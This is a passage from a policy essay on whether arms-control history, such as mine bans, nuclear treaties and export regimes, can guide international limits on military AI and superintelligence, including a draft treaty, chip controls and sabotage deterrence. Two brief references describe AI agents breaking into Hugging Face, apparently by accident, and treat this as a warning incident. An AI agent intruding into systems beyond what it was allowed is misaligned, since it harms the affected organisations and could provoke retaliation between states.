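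Both treaties still had considerable effects. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Members of the cluster-munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. The stigma also had an effect in some countries outside the treaties. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

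These gains have proved fragile where countries feel threatened. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. A paper for this year's review of the treaty also acknowledges that fewer countries are joining and that others continue to make, transfer and use the weapons (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Casualties had risen again to more than 6,000 in 2024.

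The five countries that left the mine treaty all border Russia, which never accepted either ban. Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they were content to forgo weapons that their most dangerous neighbour kept. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, most of them far from any such threat.

A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would probably be stricter than anything the CCW can produce, and governments could finish it sooner. But support would be harder to win than it was for the mine ban. By 1997 many officers regarded anti-personnel mines as an old weapon of limited use, and photographs of children who had lost their legs made the mines hard to defend. Armies see autonomous weapons as the future, and the countries nearest Russia would be unlikely to sign. Such a treaty might still keep the weapons out of many arsenals and make it harder for armed groups to buy them, but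 it would do little to limit their use in a war between major powers.

Moving the talks to another forum may be most useful as a threat. In September, Russia's delegate called such a move "counterproductive", and India and South Korea warned against parallel sets of rules. If these states mean what they said, the majority can use the threat to bargain before 2028. But the threat is not very convincing yet, because South Africa, which wants binding rules, also argued against moving.

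### Summits on military AI

Some governments have tried an approach that requires neither a treaty nor consensus. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each summit produces a non-binding declaration that any government can endorse. The declarations cover all military uses of AI, including software that suggests targets to an officer.

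About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed text. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China both declined.

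The text had become more specific each time, which may have discouraged some governments, and the US administration had changed since Seoul. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma.

The result in Spain also weakens the American case for a non-binding document in Geneva. The United States refused to sign a non-binding document affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons nine months before it argued that such documents are quicker to agree and easier to revise. That argument may be right, but the United States may object to the limits themselves as much as to their legal force. If so, making the Geneva text voluntary would not be enough to win its support.

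## Which lessons carry over to AI?

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient India to the present, and asked why some had worked. Their summary table, taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis, lists 44 attempts. By a simple count, they rate 24 as successful or largely successful and six as failures. The other 14 were short-lived, collapsed later, had mixed results or left too little evidence to judge.

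The list makes arms control look more successful than it is, because it contains only attempts and leaves out all the weapons that nobody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth themselves call arms control the exception. Some of the successes were also easy, such as keeping weapons out of Antarctica and off the moon, where states had little use for them. Some ratings are generous too. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one of the exceptions was the enormous Soviet programme.

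Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how much states want a limit and how well they can keep it. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror, which they define broadly to include needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order or a tense peace. How well they can keep it depends on how clear the limit is, whether armed forces can follow it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many countries have to take part.

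Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but it let a barely trained peasant kill an armoured knight, and it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century. Japan almost gave up firearms for 250 years. Its rulers had no serious enemy at home or abroad, so they lost nothing by it until 1853, when American warships arrived and faced coastal cannons more than 200 years old. Neither the United States nor China is in that position with AI.

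### Launch, attack and superintelligence

The same factors give quite different answers for different kinds of human control:

| Factor | Launching nuclear weapons | Attacks on the battlefield | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of removing the human | Low for most nuclear states | High and rising | Perhaps decisive, if the system obeys |
| Horror | Extreme | Disputed | Extreme, but nobody has seen it |
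| Effect on stability | A false alarm could start a nuclear war | Fighting could outrun commanders | Rivals might attack an unfinished project |
| Clarity | High: a human decides on each launch | Low: states still dispute what to prohibit | Low, unless the size of training runs stands in for it |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Hard under fire | Uncertain, since developers could cross the line by accident |
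| Verifiability | Very low | Low | Low for software, higher for chips |
| Parties needed | Nine states | Most armies, and some armed groups | Two at first, more as costs fall |

The nuclear pledge does well on everything except verification. Lamberth and Scharre think a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. But this matters less than usual, because a country would gain little from cheating. A government that learned its rival had handed the launch decision to a machine would have good reason to be frightened, but hardly any reason to do the same. The main exception would be a country that expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders and so might want its missiles to retaliate automatically.

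On the battlefield, a rule that a human must approve each attack resembles the old rules for submarines more than the ban on poison gas. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take the crew on board. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine, and the rule collapsed. A drone would also be at a disadvantage if it had to wait for approval while the enemy jammed its radio link. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

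Complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, so governments might do better with narrow but absolute limits. For example, they could ban weapons designed to hunt people. The ban could define these weapons by their purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because technical definitions soon go out of date. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Other navies could check compliance by watching whether a ship keeps its distance, without knowing anything about its software.

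Superintelligence is the hardest case to judge. States have rarely given up a weapon they expected to be decisive, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. Learning the danger of superintelligence that way might be too late, so states may have to learn it from smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

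Accidents can also destroy an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned their restraint. An AI company could break a limit by accident too, so an agreement would need a procedure for admitting mistakes before the other side retaliates.

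### Is AI too different?

Nineteenth-century governments tried to limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, submarines and gas. That history helps answer the usual objection to these comparisons with arms control, which is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth liken AI to electricity, and say that a pledge of "no AI" would be like those governments promising "no industrialization". When limits on particular weapons failed, it was because of how the weapons worked in war, not because nobody could define a submarine or because civilians also used engines. The effort also took patience, as the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

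A more serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of two of OpenAI's early systems, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but somebody leaked it online. A single leak can give a model to every government and criminal gang with the computers to run it, whereas North Korea's bomb did not give anyone else a bomb. The nuclear treaty has survived several failures like North Korea's, but an agreement on the most dangerous AI models might not survive one leak.

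AI also changes faster, and private firms develop most of it. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a comparable fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

Advanced chips are the main reason to compare AI control with nuclear arms control. Like enriched uranium, they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model but far fewer to run one, so limits on chips can restrict training much more effectively than they can restrict the use of a finished model.

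*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy make most of the points above, and add that governments disagree about the dangers of AI. Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the analogy is still useful because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, helps people avoid methods that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once considered equally bold ones.

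The most valuable lessons seem to be warnings. Several of the works, including one by Boudreaux and colleagues, cite the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that would make the leading country's advantage permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On this view, a comparable deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

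But Hatz takes her defence of the analogy a little too far. She counts a nuclear policy in the analogy's favour if it would suit AI, but also if we learn something from finding that it would not, so it is hard to see what could count against the analogy. She also left out of her review works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some of the sceptics.

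### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, have drafted a treaty that, like older arms-control treaties, relies on numerical limits, lists and inspectors. It would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and the cap would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 operations, because by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the main cap, many of them freely available.

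Within 120 days, each country would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and register it. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any registered chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The draft's restrictions on research would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to enforce them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Members would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out or cheated, and could then disrupt those countries' AI projects.

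Almost every part of the proposal has a precedent. The cap on training resembles a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the register resembles the lists of weapons that the superpowers exchanged under START I. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants even though it is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

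The draft also borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but seems to weaken it. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. Under the draft, a council made up at first of the United States and China must approve each inspection by consensus, so as worded, either country might be able to block an inspection of itself. Baruch's 1946 plan tried to avoid a similar problem by denying countries a veto over punishment for violations. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites to check on the other.

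The draft would give two governments great power over a technology that everyone uses, along with a reason to watch researchers, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, but argue that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could dominate everyone else. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is a long way off, people would live under surveillance for years with little benefit.

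Another difficulty is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree, but expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders act. In the hypothetical race between two states, a 10% risk made cooperation much easier. But leaders would first have to believe the figure, which many experts dispute. The draft therefore includes a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency.

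Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Governments have not adopted such a ban. Even Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, rejects a complete stop. Better algorithms are also weakening the proposed limit. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at the limit in November 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train a year earlier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about that many operations.

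### An inspectorate, or a panel

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence. Researchers have since suggested many versions. Such an agency might set safety standards, do research, inspect data centres and help poorer countries use AI.

Most of the studies Hatz reviewed express doubts about applying the IAEA model to AI. The IAEA can report a violation but has struggled to get anyone to act on it, and software is harder to track than uranium. An AI agency might also take too long to set up. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and a similar delay after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would last until 2034.

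Supporters have mostly responded by making the plan less like the IAEA. Some would combine features of several organisations, including the civil aviation standards body, and others would focus on chips, the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. These changes address some of the technical objections, but inspectors also need a rule to enforce. The IAEA got most of its inspection work only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI agency founded before governments had agreed on any limit would have little to inspect.

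No such agency exists for AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a more modest body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts are to summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks each year, without telling governments what to do. The panel follows the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science since 1990.

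A shared judgement of the danger could remove one obstacle to restraint. The panel might also help define the common risk levels that CICIR has proposed. But its mandate excludes military AI, and a few companies hold much of the best evidence about advanced systems. The United States, whose government matters most here, also objected when the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, so it may give the panel's findings less weight than other governments do.

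Climate change also shows that governments would still have much to settle after agreeing on the risks of AI. They have broadly accepted for decades that people are warming the planet, but they still argue about who should cut emissions first.

### One country's supplier regime

Some arms control works by agreement among sellers. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have missiles themselves but limit what they sell to others, which is why Scharre and Lamberth call such groups "security cartels". In October 2022 the United States began something similar for AI when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, including chips made in other countries. It could do so because chipmakers around the world depended on American manufacturing equipment.

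These controls can work even if they leak. Smuggling a few hundred chips into China would not enable anyone to train a leading model, because that takes many thousands. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the first rules affected only about 1% of the Chinese chip market. They expected that share to grow as the restricted chips became ordinary.

The nuclear suppliers, however, agreed on their rules together, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The US chip controls offer China nothing in return for restraint, and Washington can change them whenever it likes, so China can't count on getting more chips by making promises about how it uses AI. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department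 tightened the rules again.

The controls may also destroy the advantage they depend on. China was importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year, which gave it a strong reason to build its own industry and gave foreign equipment makers a strong reason to redesign their machines without American parts. If they succeed, advanced chips will come from more places, and a future agreement will be harder to verify. Scharre and Lamberth recognise this danger but still think export controls could keep the technology easier to restrict. They advise governments to use the controls carefully and with the long term in mind.

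The controls seem to be slowing Chinese laboratories down, but they have also made Beijing more suspicious of American proposals for restraint. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger.

"Chips for Peace", a scheme the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, would restore the missing half of the bargain by offering countries benefits in return for restraint. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and together withhold chips and other essentials from countries that stayed out. If China could join on those terms, the controls would give it a reason to accept limits, whereas at present they mainly encourage it to find other suppliers.

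### Sabotage instead of a signature

Rival states may restrain each other without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every government would expect this, none would try to build it. Sabotage is attractive because a state could act before its rival became too powerful to punish.

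*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome and gives several precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and damage what the other was building. None of its precedents meets that condition very well, because in each case the attacker was much stronger or already at war, and had little to fear from sabotage in return.

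Companies could also learn to protect themselves from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. This is probably some way off. RAND judges that no firm can secure a model against the most capable states, which suggests that determined saboteurs could get in too. But every security improvement that protects a model from theft would also make it harder to sabotage.

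Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to a related criticism, that they are encouraging attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists did when they wrote about nuclear deterrence, and suggesting how to keep it stable. They also present physical attacks as a last resort. This clears them of warmongering but doesn't answer the worry about better security, because if security improves enough to stop the other methods from working, only physical attacks remain.

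An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory's data centre instead, Beijing might have responded in kind. Countries that relied on MAIM would therefore need a reliable way to communicate about incidents even more than countries that did not.

The threat of sabotage could help enforce an agreement. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips at declared sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if the owner broke the treaty. The threat would be much the same as under MAIM, but governments would have agreed beforehand on what would justify carrying it out.
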